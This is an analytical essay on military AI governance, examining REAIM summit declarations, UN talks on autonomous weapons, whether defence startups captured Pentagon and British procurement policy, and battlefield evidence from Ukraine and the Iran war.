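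In September 2024, 96 states sent representatives to the second summit, in Seoul, according to Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*. More than 60 endorsed its Blueprint for Action. China, India and Israel did not, and the organisers had excluded Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024).

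Support fell at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that 85 states attended but only 40 had endorsed the "Pathways to Action" by 26 February. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsing states, including Britain, Germany and Ukraine. "Pathways to Action" was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

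RSIS's analysts say the talks lost momentum when the organisers postponed the summit from 2025. They also point to worse relations between the United States and China, and disputes between Washington and Europe, including one over Greenland. They reject the idea that the General Assembly drew support away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the resolutions there.

But the sponsors can't control which forum other states prefer. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) facilitated before the summit. Many states wanted formal talks to stay within the United Nations, especially those with too little money and staff to also take part in talks elsewhere. Competition from the General Assembly may therefore explain some of the missing endorsements.

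The talks in A Coruña also gave some indication of how much states would accept from outside experts. The Netherlands had set up a Global Commission, with members from several sectors and disciplines, to give strategic advice on military AI, and the commission published its report in September 2025. In RSIS's reading, the Pathways to Action reflects two of the commission's five core recommendations: to base the use of military AI on law and ethics, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life.

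States left out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS's analysts attribute the first omission to nuclear-armed states, all of which had opposed a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. The analysts think cost explains the other two. The loss of the expert network may matter most in practice, because governments without their own software testers could have turned to it for help.

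### Did the risk of delay gain ground?

If the startups' view of risk spread through these summits, the later texts should stress the danger of adopting AI too slowly more than the earlier ones. The table compares REAIM's Call to Action (2023), Blueprint for Action (2024) and Pathways to Action (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks of use | Unreliable systems, unclear liability, unintended escalation | Design flaws, bias, misuse, an arms race, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict | Bias, loss of control, escalation, manipulated data, progress that outpaces testing |
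| Risk of delay | Military disadvantage | None | None |
| Benefits | Better use of data, better decisions, less harm to civilians | Precision, efficiency, civilian protection, peacekeeping, arms control checks | Less danger to troops, civilian protection, faster and better-informed decisions |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Human control over decisions to use them | Not mentioned |
| Role of industry | Share good practice, within limits of commercial secrecy | Join exchanges with states | Work with states on research and improve the design of user interfaces |

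The risk of delay appears only in the first text. In 2023 states recognised that "failure to adopt AI in a timely manner may result in a military disadvantage". In the same sentence, they warned that adopting it too early, without enough testing, could cause harm, and they ranked neither risk above the other.

The 2024 wording doesn't present slowness as a danger. The closest it comes is a statement that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, which reassures developers. In 2026 states warned instead that AI might advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentioned "Artificial Superintelligence". This warning is closer to what some model providers say about their own products than to anything in Anduril's manifesto. The concern may also have come from governments, since officials in several regions raised it during the consultations.

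States also used the word "opportunities" less over time. They referred repeatedly to AI's opportunities in 2023, once in 2024, in the phrase "benefits and opportunities of AI", and in 2026 only when citing the title of the Global Commission's report. They still emphasise the benefits. The 2026 text begins by stating that responsible military AI "can and should" contribute to peace, and it lists the benefits before the risks.

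The 2024 text lists an arms race among the risks, but the 2026 text doesn't. That omission does help the case for faster adoption, because an arms race is the main reason to fear that speed will make everyone less safe. It is not clear who wanted the phrase removed.

The timing doesn't fit the idea that startups captured the summits. The warning about delay had already disappeared from the texts by the time Palantir's Shyam Sankar published his theses in October 2024 and Palmer Luckey gave his TED talk the following April. But the group of signatories had also changed. The United States, where the startups have the best access to officials, endorsed the first two texts but not the third. States that worry most about delay may have stopped signing, which would make it easier for the rest to agree on caution.

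None of the texts sets an acceptable level of harm or requires anyone to prove that a system is safe. In 2026 states agreed to "consider" risk assessments and to promote testing "proportionate to intended benefits and risks". A ministry that expects a large benefit from a new drone could read this as permission to test it less. The wording also allows a stricter reading, which is probably why 45 governments could accept it.

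### The General Assembly's discussions

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general in 2024. A second, in 2025, called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, planned for June 2026. States can use the exchange to compare positions, but they can't adopt rules there. UNIDIR scheduled its conference on AI, security and ethics back to back with the exchange, which gave companies and researchers a chance to contribute in the same week.

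The Assembly has also dealt with autonomous weapons separately. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. Far fewer states pressed for binding rules in Geneva a month later. A government can easily support a resolution because it doesn't have to change anything about its own weapons.

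### Which companies take part?

Industry's clearest role at the A Coruña summit was in a side project, a voluntary framework for responsible conduct by companies that work on military AI. UNIDIR (2026) and the UN human rights office presented the framework, which is meant to give governments a common standard when they buy. Before presenting it, the two bodies held a closed meeting with industry representatives at the summit. Collaborators on the framework from Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation joined them.

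Microsoft also helps fund the UNIDIR programme that ran the consultations, along with seven governments. South Korea and Spain paid for the study itself. Microsoft has thus both supported an institute that advises states and helped with guidelines for companies like itself. UNIDIR could hardly write practical guidelines without asking companies how they build and test their products, and Microsoft's involvement doesn't make the guidelines weak. But a company that takes part in drafting can explain why a requirement would be too expensive, while people who live near a battlefield have no comparable place in a closed meeting.

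UNIDIR's account names no defence startup or prime contractor among the collaborators. Palantir attended a 2025 workshop on military AI held by SIPRI, a research institute, but states don't make decisions at such meetings. Startups may have attended the summits unnoticed, since the summits are open to industry and published accounts name few companies.

Participants in Afina's consultations noticed a similar difference. Larger technology companies often engage to some degree with responsible AI, sometimes through voluntary coalitions, while specialised defence companies may not devote resources to it. A startup with a few large customers also has less to gain from a non-binding summit than from a meeting at the Pentagon. Microsoft sells to governments and civilian customers worldwide, so a common set of expectations could spare it from meeting different demands in each country.

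### States that expect to buy

Most states in the consultations expected to buy military AI from abroad instead of developing it. They therefore had concerns that are less prominent in the debate between speed and caution, including that a system trained on data from elsewhere might not suit local conditions. For example, software that learned to recognise military vehicles in Europe might misjudge the pickup trucks that both farmers and fighters drive in the Sahel.

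Participants also warned that, after an accident, buyers in the Global South might have no effective legal means of holding a foreign supplier responsible unless the contract made the supplier's liability clear. They wanted suppliers to pass on technical knowledge with the product and disclose how they had trained it. In an exercise about a fictional purchase, they asked what the "success rate" displayed by a system means.

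Suppose a drone hits its aim point in 190 of 200 trials, and the supplier reports 95 per cent success. If 20 of those 190 points were the wrong target, the drone hit the right target in only 170 trials, or 85 per cent. Without access to the test records, a buyer can't discover this.

Priorities also varied by region. African states were especially worried that armed groups would obtain the technology. In West Asia and the Middle East, several states were most concerned about AI in crises between nuclear powers, and participants there mentioned the growing power of large technology companies. Several Latin American states objected to describing greater lethality as an "opportunity" because they thought it contradicted the idea of responsible AI. Some had refused to endorse the earlier summit texts because they wanted more emphasis on preventing harm, or feared that mentioning nuclear weapons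 would make those weapons seem legitimate.

Other states took a view closer to the startups'. They argued that, given how wars are now fought, developing and using military AI was a "responsible" imperative, provided that it complied with international law. Afina doesn't name or count these states, so readers can't tell whether they were mostly states with companies to support. In the European and North American meeting, participants linked the demand for rapid development to the war in Ukraine and said that industry was accelerating it. They also questioned the assumption that regulation holds back innovation.

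### Why are the results so weak?

SIPRI finds three weaknesses in these talks: industry has no defined role, states agree on too little, and many governments lack the technical capacity to test what companies tell them.

Companies have no defined role in the talks, which makes their influence difficult to trace. A company may speak at a summit, fund a study or advise a delegation, and each leaves a different record or none. The lack of a defined role also leaves diplomats without reliable access to people who know how the products fail. But clearer rules on participation would probably not have changed the result in November, because the delegates were arguing over whether to negotiate binding rules, which evidence from engineers can't settle.

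Afina's findings support SIPRI's point about technical capacity. Many states described shortages of money, expertise and digital infrastructure, and some doubted they could buy AI responsibly. These shortages help explain why states ask for guidance they could apply to a contract. They are a much weaker explanation for the lack of a treaty, because the United States and Russia have plenty of weapons engineers and still opposed binding rules.

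Disagreement among states is the most important of the three weaknesses SIPRI identifies. The usual explanation for this disagreement is that no state wants to restrain itself while its rivals carry on. Suppose a government values a treaty at 1 if its rival complies, and expects a loss of 4 if the rival secretly cheats. Joining is worthwhile only if the government is more than 80 per cent sure that the rival will comply. Few defence ministries could be that sure, because limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify.

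This fear is a good reason not to join a treaty, but a weaker reason to stop others from negotiating one. New rules under the CCW are written as protocols, and each state chooses which to accept. The United States could have let the talks begin and then refused to join any protocol they produced. It may have opposed the talks because a treaty can affect even states that don't join, by making allies less willing to host a weapon or investors less willing to fund it. Suppliers would share the concern about investors.

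Russia gave a simpler reason at the preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate said that existing law was enough, that he saw no convincing case for new limits, and that autonomous weapons had major advantages that could reduce harm. Luckey makes much the same argument about precision. Governments may have fears they don't mention in public, but judging by its statement, Russia wants these weapons, and it did not need an American startup to persuade it.

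Because the talks require consensus, Russia could have blocked a treaty alone, even if American companies had no influence in Washington and the United States had supported one. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blamed years of stalemate largely on states that use the consensus rule to prevent progress. During the November conference, Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

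The omission of nuclear weapons from the 2026 summit text also suggests that companies may benefit from weak international rules without having caused them. Startups that sell drones and battlefield software have little obvious commercial interest in who authorises a nuclear strike, yet nuclear-armed states resisted limits in that area too.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, but American support would still matter. In 2017 a majority of states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons at a UN conference where no single state had a veto, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would leave most of the largest arsenals unrestricted. It could still affect suppliers if enough of its members were customers, since companies would have to offer those states weapons that met its terms.

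## Is this influence, or do governments and suppliers agree for other reasons?

Defence startups and many officials now agree that armed forces buy technology too slowly. Startups may have persuaded officials, officials may have reached this view on their own, or startups may have learned it from officials. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about how to tell these possibilities apart, mostly in studies of railways, airlines and banks.

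### From who benefits to who caused it

The economist George Stigler wrote the classic account of how industries gain control of regulation in a 1971 article. A state can subsidise companies or keep out their competitors, so they have good reason to seek control over what it does. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now closely associate him with the idea.

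Stigler argued that researchers should infer a policy's purpose from who gained and who lost, not from its stated aims. His method gives an odd result for Other Transactions, the flexible contracts that the Pentagon now prefers for software. Palantir and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, promoted these contracts in public, but most of the money has gone to the established prime contractors. Someone applying his method would conclude that those contractors, rather than Palantir or Schmidt, were the most likely influence on the policy.

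In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reject inferring that a group influenced a rule from the fact that it benefits, because every rule benefits somebody. They give the example of a father and son who argue bitterly a few days before someone murders the father. The police should question the son, but the argument alone isn't enough to convict him.

Their own test has three parts, and the table applies it to two cases in which officials did much of what suppliers wanted.

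| What a researcher must show | The Pentagon's purchasing overhaul (2025) | Britain's review of software buying (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong | Disputed, because speed may save soldiers while weaker checks may cost lives and money | Disputed for the same reasons |
| A move away from that interest and towards the industry's | The industry gained, but nobody has shown that the public lost | The same |
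| Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move | The companies campaigned, but the effect is uncertain | Palantir led the group that wrote the recommendations, and the ministry carried out many of them |

Neither case passes the whole test. Britain comes closer because its documents connect the companies' proposals to the ministry's decisions, but a ministry can take a supplier's advice and still serve the public well. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases of capture, because they think people diagnose capture far too readily.

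They also distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, and weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation. If suppliers had weakened the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons, for example, the review might still prevent some accidents. Evidence of capture would then be a reason to repair the review rather than abolish it.

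The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggests in the online magazine ProMarket that researchers could take it from the laws Congress has passed. In defence, those laws set competing aims. Congress has told the Pentagon to look for commercial products before developing its own, but also to test major weapons in realistic conditions before producing them in quantity. Buying more commercial software serves the first aim, while halving the staff of the test office threatens the second. There is much stronger evidence that companies pressed for the software purchases than for the staff cuts.

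### How officials come to share an industry's view

An official can adopt a supplier's view without taking a bribe or hoping for a job. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this "cultural capture" and describes three ways it can happen. Officials are more likely to accept ideas from people they see as part of their own group (identity), look up to (status) or know socially (relationships).

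Kwak supports the theory with psychological experiments. When researchers divided people into groups at random or by some trivial feature, participants gave more money to members of their own group. In another experiment, people took a trivia quiz and researchers labelled some of them "stars", in effect at random. The stars received better offers in a bargaining game unrelated to the quiz.

All three mechanisms could work in the Pentagon. An executive in an Army uniform may seem like a colleague, and the founder of a company worth billions has a status that few civil servants can match. Relationships may form on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the 15 members appointed in the summer of 2026 include Theo Wold of Palantir and the investors Marc Andreessen and Blake Masters.

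Kwak also noted that before the financial crisis, no American agency had consumer protection as its main task, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers. The Pentagon's closest equivalent to such an agency is its staff who work on civilian harm, and the administration has cut back that work. Other officials may care about foreign civilians, but they work mostly with soldiers and suppliers.

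The theory is almost impossible to test on a real decision. An experimenter can assign status at random, but a historian can't rerun a Pentagon meeting with less prominent participants to see whether the outcome changes. Kwak (2016) concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, calling regulatory decisions "always overdetermined", meaning that several causes were present and each might have been enough.

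### Dependence on the industry's information

Officials may also depend on companies for facts. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who uses "information capture" for cases in which interest groups overwhelm an agency with complex material. Even when the material is manageable, an honest official may be unable to check what a company says. The Pentagon had this problem with its suppliers' worksheets on responsible AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a similar point about lawmakers, who know they don't understand AI and turn for help to technology companies that have a stake in the answer.

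Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined whether companies capture regulators through the information they supply when American agencies invite comments on proposed policies. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone allow this kind of capture.

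This finding is weak evidence about military AI, because the law that requires agencies to invite public comments exempts military functions. A supplier can brief a general on its software in private, and no university will see the briefing or reply to it. Tran and colleagues also report a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An official who mentions a company's argument may therefore be rejecting it.

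For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how companies might influence AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or steering attention towards some problems and away from others. Nine named managing information, and seven named influence through status. These counts reflect what the experts worry about and don't measure how often each method works.

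Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, searched for them in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common arguments in favour of industry were that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent of the articles) and that it is "red tape" (15 per cent). The startups make both arguments about military purchasing.

The researchers say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their method also relied heavily on judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately, and before discussing their answers they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21. One reader classed a report about a partnership between Helsing and the French AI company Mistral as economic coercion of a government, but the other did not, and the team dropped the label. One of the 27 mechanisms is "government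 adopting industry framing", which a researcher can establish only by showing that the industry used the framing first.

### Why military buying is an unusual case

Theories of capture usually involve a regulator that restrains an industry to protect the industry's customers. In defence, the state is the customer. It decides what it needs, buys the product, writes the rules for using it and sends its own people into battle with it. A general who believes a drone maker's exaggerated claims may lose soldiers, whereas a bank regulator may never suffer for believing a bank's. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to resist bad advice. That reason is weaker when taxpayers or civilians in another country bear the consequences.

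Many of the rules also restrain the armed forces more directly than they restrain suppliers. If the Pentagon relaxes Directive 3000.09, for example, it may be because the armed forces wanted more freedom rather than because companies pressed for the change.

The Pentagon is also often the only buyer for a company's missiles, so the company has to describe them in terms that officials like. If officials worry about Taiwan, its salespeople will talk about Taiwan. The supplier's public warnings can therefore match the government's fears, as they would under capture, but because the government influenced the supplier.

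The Pentagon has much less power when it buys commercial software. Lauren Dailey, a former purchasing specialist at the Pentagon's innovation unit, said in 2021 that in Silicon Valley the department was "not even an important minority buyer". It had to change how it did business to attract companies with plenty of other customers. Such companies can influence purchasing rules without lobbying, by declining to bid. But once a company has become an important supplier, the state can put severe pressure on it, as it did with Anthropic.

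### War, China and elected leaders

The war in Ukraine gave governments a good reason to value speed and to buy intelligence tools before a war starts. Bienvenue and colleagues write that when Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's armed forces could not manage essential intelligence tasks, and private companies supplied the missing tools. Two years later, at least 18 American technology companies were supporting Ukraine's war effort or its civilian needs.

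Companies also helped shape what foreign officials learned from Ukraine. Startups advertise their products as "battle-tested" there, and Palantir has claimed that its software is responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting, a claim outsiders have barely been able to verify. Ukraine's government, however, developed its own system, Delta, partly to keep control of its command software. Delta began as a digital map and now serves most of the armed forces. Ukraine's experience therefore supports the startups' warning about delay more than their remedy of buying from private companies.

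The war with Iran can explain less, because it began in February 2026, after Hegseth had announced his purchasing overhaul. It may have influenced later decisions, such as the September memorandum on defences against drones.

Competition with China is a more important explanation in the United States, and it predates most of the startups. But companies have also influenced how Washington sees China. In *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, Fang describes how a congressional commission on China recommended in November 2024 a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, has also been a senior adviser at Palantir. Fang finds no definitive evidence that such AI is among Beijing's top priorities. China's progress in drones and batteries is much easier to observe,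 and officials don't depend on Palantir for information about it.

Elected leaders also have their own preferences. Trump favours deregulation in many fields unrelated to weapons, so he would probably have cut some purchasing rules anyway. His predecessors also wanted faster access to commercial technology. Under Joe Biden, defence secretary Lloyd Austin set up an Office of Strategic Capital in 2022 to attract private investment. Because both parties have supported the policy, the startups' recent alliance with Trump is unlikely to have created it, although the alliance may help explain why he has pursued it so aggressively.

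Chatham House attributes the growth of military AI in Europe to rising defence budgets, worsening security and the fear of depending on other countries for vital technology. That fear leads governments to look for alternatives to American startups, which would be hard to explain if those startups were behind European policy.

The primes' continued dominance is another reason to doubt the startups' influence. According to Fang, the hundred leading venture-backed defence companies receive less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. The five largest primes receive about a third of its contract money. If startups controlled the Pentagon, they would presumably receive more of this money. But budgets change slowly, because the Pentagon has to maintain ships and aircraft it ordered decades ago. A startup could change how officials think about the next purchase long before it earned more from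 the Pentagon than Lockheed Martin does.

### Tracing one claim

Governments and suppliers both often claim that slow purchasing is the main danger, which makes the claim a good test of influence. It combines three ideas with different histories: that the Pentagon buys slowly, that its procedures keep useful technology from the troops, and that this is worse than the mistakes a faster system would make.

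**Who said it first?** Officials expressed the first two ideas long before the neo-primes had any influence.

| Year | What the government did | Where the startups stood |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Congress required agencies to consider commercial products before developing new ones | Palantir and Anduril did not exist |
| 2001 | Defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that burdensome rules were driving companies away | Palantir's founders started it two years later |
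| 2014 | The Third Offset Strategy aimed to stay ahead of China and Russia through AI and automation | Palantir was selling to the government, but Anduril did not exist |
| 2015 | Defence secretary Ash Carter announced an innovation unit in Silicon Valley that would sign contracts in months instead of years | Shield AI's founders started it that year |
| 2017 | The Pentagon began Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI | Anduril's founders started it that year, and Google worked on Maven |

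Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, developed much of the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to offset an adversary's strengths with better technology. Officials assumed that private companies had overtaken the Pentagon in the technologies it needed, so they went looking for suppliers.

The startups had little political power at the time. According to the Bulletin, nine prominent AI companies that now work for the Pentagon spent about $650,000 a year on defence lobbying a decade ago, compared with $7.7 million recently. But older technology companies already had some access, and Schmidt advised the Pentagon during these years. The dates show that Anduril did not originate the complaint, but they do not rule out earlier influence from Silicon Valley.

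The third idea, that delay is worse than error, is harder to date. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) quotes the Pentagon's warning, in its 2018 AI strategy, that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". The Pentagon treated delay as a serious risk there, but didn't claim that mistakes matter less. Hegseth came much closer to that in November 2025, when he said "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Palantir's Shyam Sankar had already argued that nothing costs more than losing, so on this idea a company executive spoke before the official who made it policy.

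The similarities between officials' and companies' wording are mostly too general to show that officials copied the companies. Hegseth's distinction between acquisition risk and operational risk sounds more like Pentagon management than a startup's manifesto. Austin used the phrase "valley of death", as startups do, for the gap between a successful prototype and a large contract. Companies also borrow from politicians. The title of Anduril's manifesto includes "arsenal of democracy", a phrase Franklin Roosevelt used in 1940.

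Shared language is weak evidence that companies influenced a policy, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that companies shaped the policy. The chance of finding similar language is 90 per cent if they did, and still 75 per cent if they didn't, because companies and governments have both been watching Ukraine and China. Finding similar language should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 55 per cent.

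If the observer then finds papers in which a ministry lists a company's proposals and ticks them off, the estimate should rise to about 92 per cent. This assumes that the chance of finding such papers is 60 per cent if the company shaped the policy and 5 per cent if it didn't. The British papers are this kind of evidence, but nothing comparable has come to light for Hegseth's overhaul.

**Did officials without industry ties agree?** The views of current Pentagon leaders are weak evidence of this, because some of them have such ties. Deputy secretary Steve Feinberg cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in military contractors, and Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary for critical technologies, also advises a venture capital firm. Career staff offer better evidence. Dailey was an Army purchasing official when she concluded that the department had to change, and Bowne, a serving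 officer and military lawyer, considers the Pentagon's contract law one of the main obstacles to working with AI companies.

Bowne's conclusion is not fully independent of the industry, because he reached it by surveying and interviewing people who run AI companies. He had to ask them why they accept or avoid military work, but they had an obvious interest in blaming the rules. An official with no money at stake can thus absorb the industry's view through careful research. However, Bowne also found that AI companies see the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procedures. This weakens the claim that the rules drive companies away, so he did not simply repeat what suited them.

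Without the startups, officials would almost certainly still have complained about slow purchasing, because they did so before most of the startups existed. They would probably also have kept trying to use commercial AI. When Google declined to renew its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven after employees protested in 2018, the project continued with other companies, including Palantir and Anduril. Google's departure did not change the Pentagon's aims, though the project might have struggled if every capable company had left.

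It is harder to say whether officials would have acted so forcefully without the startups' influence. Rumsfeld attacked the Pentagon's bureaucracy 24 years before Hegseth's overhaul, so that complaint alone can't explain why the largest changes came in 2025. The war in Ukraine, Trump's return to office and the startups' rapid growth all came shortly before the overhaul, so nobody can reliably measure how much each contributed.

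The startups also made delay look worse by building products. Officials may not notice a slow approval process when they have no attack drones to choose from, but once a company has 10,000 in a warehouse, they can see that every month of testing keeps those drones out of use. Startups can influence officials this way without lobbying, and the influence can be entirely legitimate if the drones work.

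### What the companies most clearly contributed

The evidence shows that defence startups did not create officials' fear of delay, but they plausibly strengthened it. They repeated the warning to Congress, advised the Army and gave officials examples of what they could buy through a faster system. But there was also a major war in Europe and a president who dislikes regulation during the same years, so the fear might have grown almost as much without the startups.

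The companies' influence is easiest to show in the remedies, and Britain's review of software buying is the clearest case. In the United States, Fang reports that Sankar suggested the Army's unit of corporate advisers before he joined it, and Palantir's lawsuit forced the Army to consider finished products. All three remedies responded to a problem that officials already recognised.

Even some of the remedies began inside the government. Companies promoted wider use of Other Transactions, for example, but NASA first used these contracts in the 1950s. Dailey, an official, noticed that a short amendment in the 2016 defence authorisation act let the Pentagon move directly from a successful prototype to production under such a contract. The innovation unit relied heavily on these agreements in about its first three years, when it awarded 104 contracts worth $354 million. Schmidt praised the approach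 before Congress in 2018, and Sankar and a coalition of software companies asked for more of it in 2023. The Pentagon's use spread to a much larger part of the budget, growing from about 1,700 awards in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, and Hegseth made the contracts a default for software in 2025.

A remedy for slow procurement can change how a government defines risk even if nobody intends it to. If a ministry judges its staff by how quickly they sign contracts, it will collect precise figures on delay. Unless it also records how often the software identifies the wrong target, its officials will know much more about the risk of delay, which suppliers warned them about, than about the danger to civilians.

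## How well does the suppliers' account of risk hold up in the field?

Suppliers claim that adopting technology late is the larger danger and that their products reduce harm. Recent wars can partly test both claims. The wars in Ukraine and Iran support the first, though mostly for cheap drones and for software that passes on warnings. The evidence for the second is weaker. Several startup products have failed in trials or in combat, and on the first day of the war with Iran, American forces using Palantir's Maven software destroyed a school.

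### What fast adoption achieved in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone boats are the clearest example of rapid development succeeding. They cost close to $250,000 each and have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, according to *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters report published by TRT World. Ukraine developed them during a war, when it could hardly have waited years for a finished design.

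The boats are weaker evidence for AI, because Ukraine got its result mostly with boats that operators steer by remote control. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. At $3 million, one would cost as much as twelve Ukrainian boats. The Navy may need the autonomy, since it is preparing to obstruct a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait, where an enemy could jam remote control.

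Bienvenue and colleagues find it hard to determine how much strategic value data-analysis software has had for Ukraine. Officers with a better picture of the battlefield presumably make better decisions, but nobody can rerun the war without the software to see how much it helped.

Countermeasures quickly made the flying drones less effective. Anduril said in a statement, reported in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, that Russian jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent. At those rates, an army needs 67 to 100 drones for every ten hits, which is a good argument for buying cheap ones in large numbers.

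The same figures are also a reason not to buy too many of one model at once. Anduril's Altius, a drone that can carry explosives, and its Ghost, a small uncrewed helicopter, both struggled with jamming early in the war. The company sent engineers to work beside Ukrainian units and redesigned the helicopter as the Ghost X, which later met new standards in the US government's jamming tests. Changing the product quickly after it failed helped. A ministry that signs a fast contract for 10,000 drones and stores them in a warehouse gets no such improvements, and it may find that the enemy has learned to jam them all.

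### What slowness has cost

American forces have been slow to adopt sea drones. In 2024 the Navy had $172 million for small and medium-sized underwater drones and planned to cut this to $101.8 million the next year, according to Marine Technology News. The lower figure was less than 0.2 per cent of its proposed procurement budget of $63 billion. But the Navy also had too few sailors who could pilot the drones or analyse their data, so faster contracts alone would have left it with equipment it couldn't use properly.

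The deaths of six American soldiers in Kuwait are the most direct evidence that being unprepared can kill. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, an Iranian attack drone hit their command post at Port Shuaiba. *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (Associated Press, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. The soldiers had taken off their protective gear about 20 minutes earlier, after an all-clear.

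Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived, complained to Congress that the post had "no dedicated protection" against Iranian drones. The Army's investigators concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, and said all American bases in Kuwait had defences against drones. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* also reports that they found American and allied forces intercepted most of Iran's strikes in those hours.

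If Ramsbottom is right, the Army left soldiers exposed to a cheap weapon four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had begun to show what such weapons could do. The risk of delay would then have fallen on identifiable people. But slow purchasing can explain only part of their exposure. The building had wooden sides, soldiers had seen intelligence placing the site on an Iranian target list, and commanders had moved the unit there from a nearby base. Better walls or another building would have required no new technology. The equipment that might have helped was a detector or an interceptor, so the case supports Hegseth's later memorandum on counter-drone approvals much better than it supports faster adoption of software that selects targets.

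The war also produced some evidence in favour of AI itself. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, says AI cut the time threat intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, cites him in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. A plane flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers less than one kilometre in three seconds, but about 270 kilometres in 20 minutes, far enough to pass a missile battery before the warning arrives.

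Conley commands the crews and has reason to praise their equipment, but his claim is plausible. The case for speed is strong here because a late warning can lead to the loss of an aircraft, while a false one usually causes a needless detour. The balance is different for a list of targets, because acting on a false entry can kill people who posed no threat.

### Did speed win the war with Iran?

More broadly, the startups claim that armed forces that decide faster will win or deter the enemy from fighting. The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of their campaign, and American forces had struck more than 13,000 within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in under 40 days and that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

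By late November, however, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Cooper told Washington in July that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of attacks with victory.

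The Iran war is the largest test so far of AI-assisted targeting by American forces, and they ran out of targets before they had defeated the enemy. It gives no support to the idea that speed is enough to win. But software that produces targets can't be blamed for a poor strategy, and the suppliers could reply that a slower war would have gone worse. A war over Taiwan would also be very different, with far more at stake in the first few days. Whether faster purchasing deters China remains untested.

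### Failures in trials and in combat

Anduril has said its Altius drones are ready for battle, and it sent about 100 of them to Ukraine in 2023 under a $40 million contract. Ukraine's security service found that they crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Palmer Luckey, the company's founder, has said the drones destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets", according to a report on LexisNexis. Both accounts could be partly true if a few drones hit expensive equipment before the rest failed, but outsiders can't check this without strike records.

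The Brennan Center for Justice describes the drones that American startups sent to Ukraine as error-prone, hard to repair and easily defeated by fairly basic jamming, and says Ukraine relied on them only to a limited extent. The startups can therefore cite the war as proof that drones matter, but it is much weaker evidence that their own products work.

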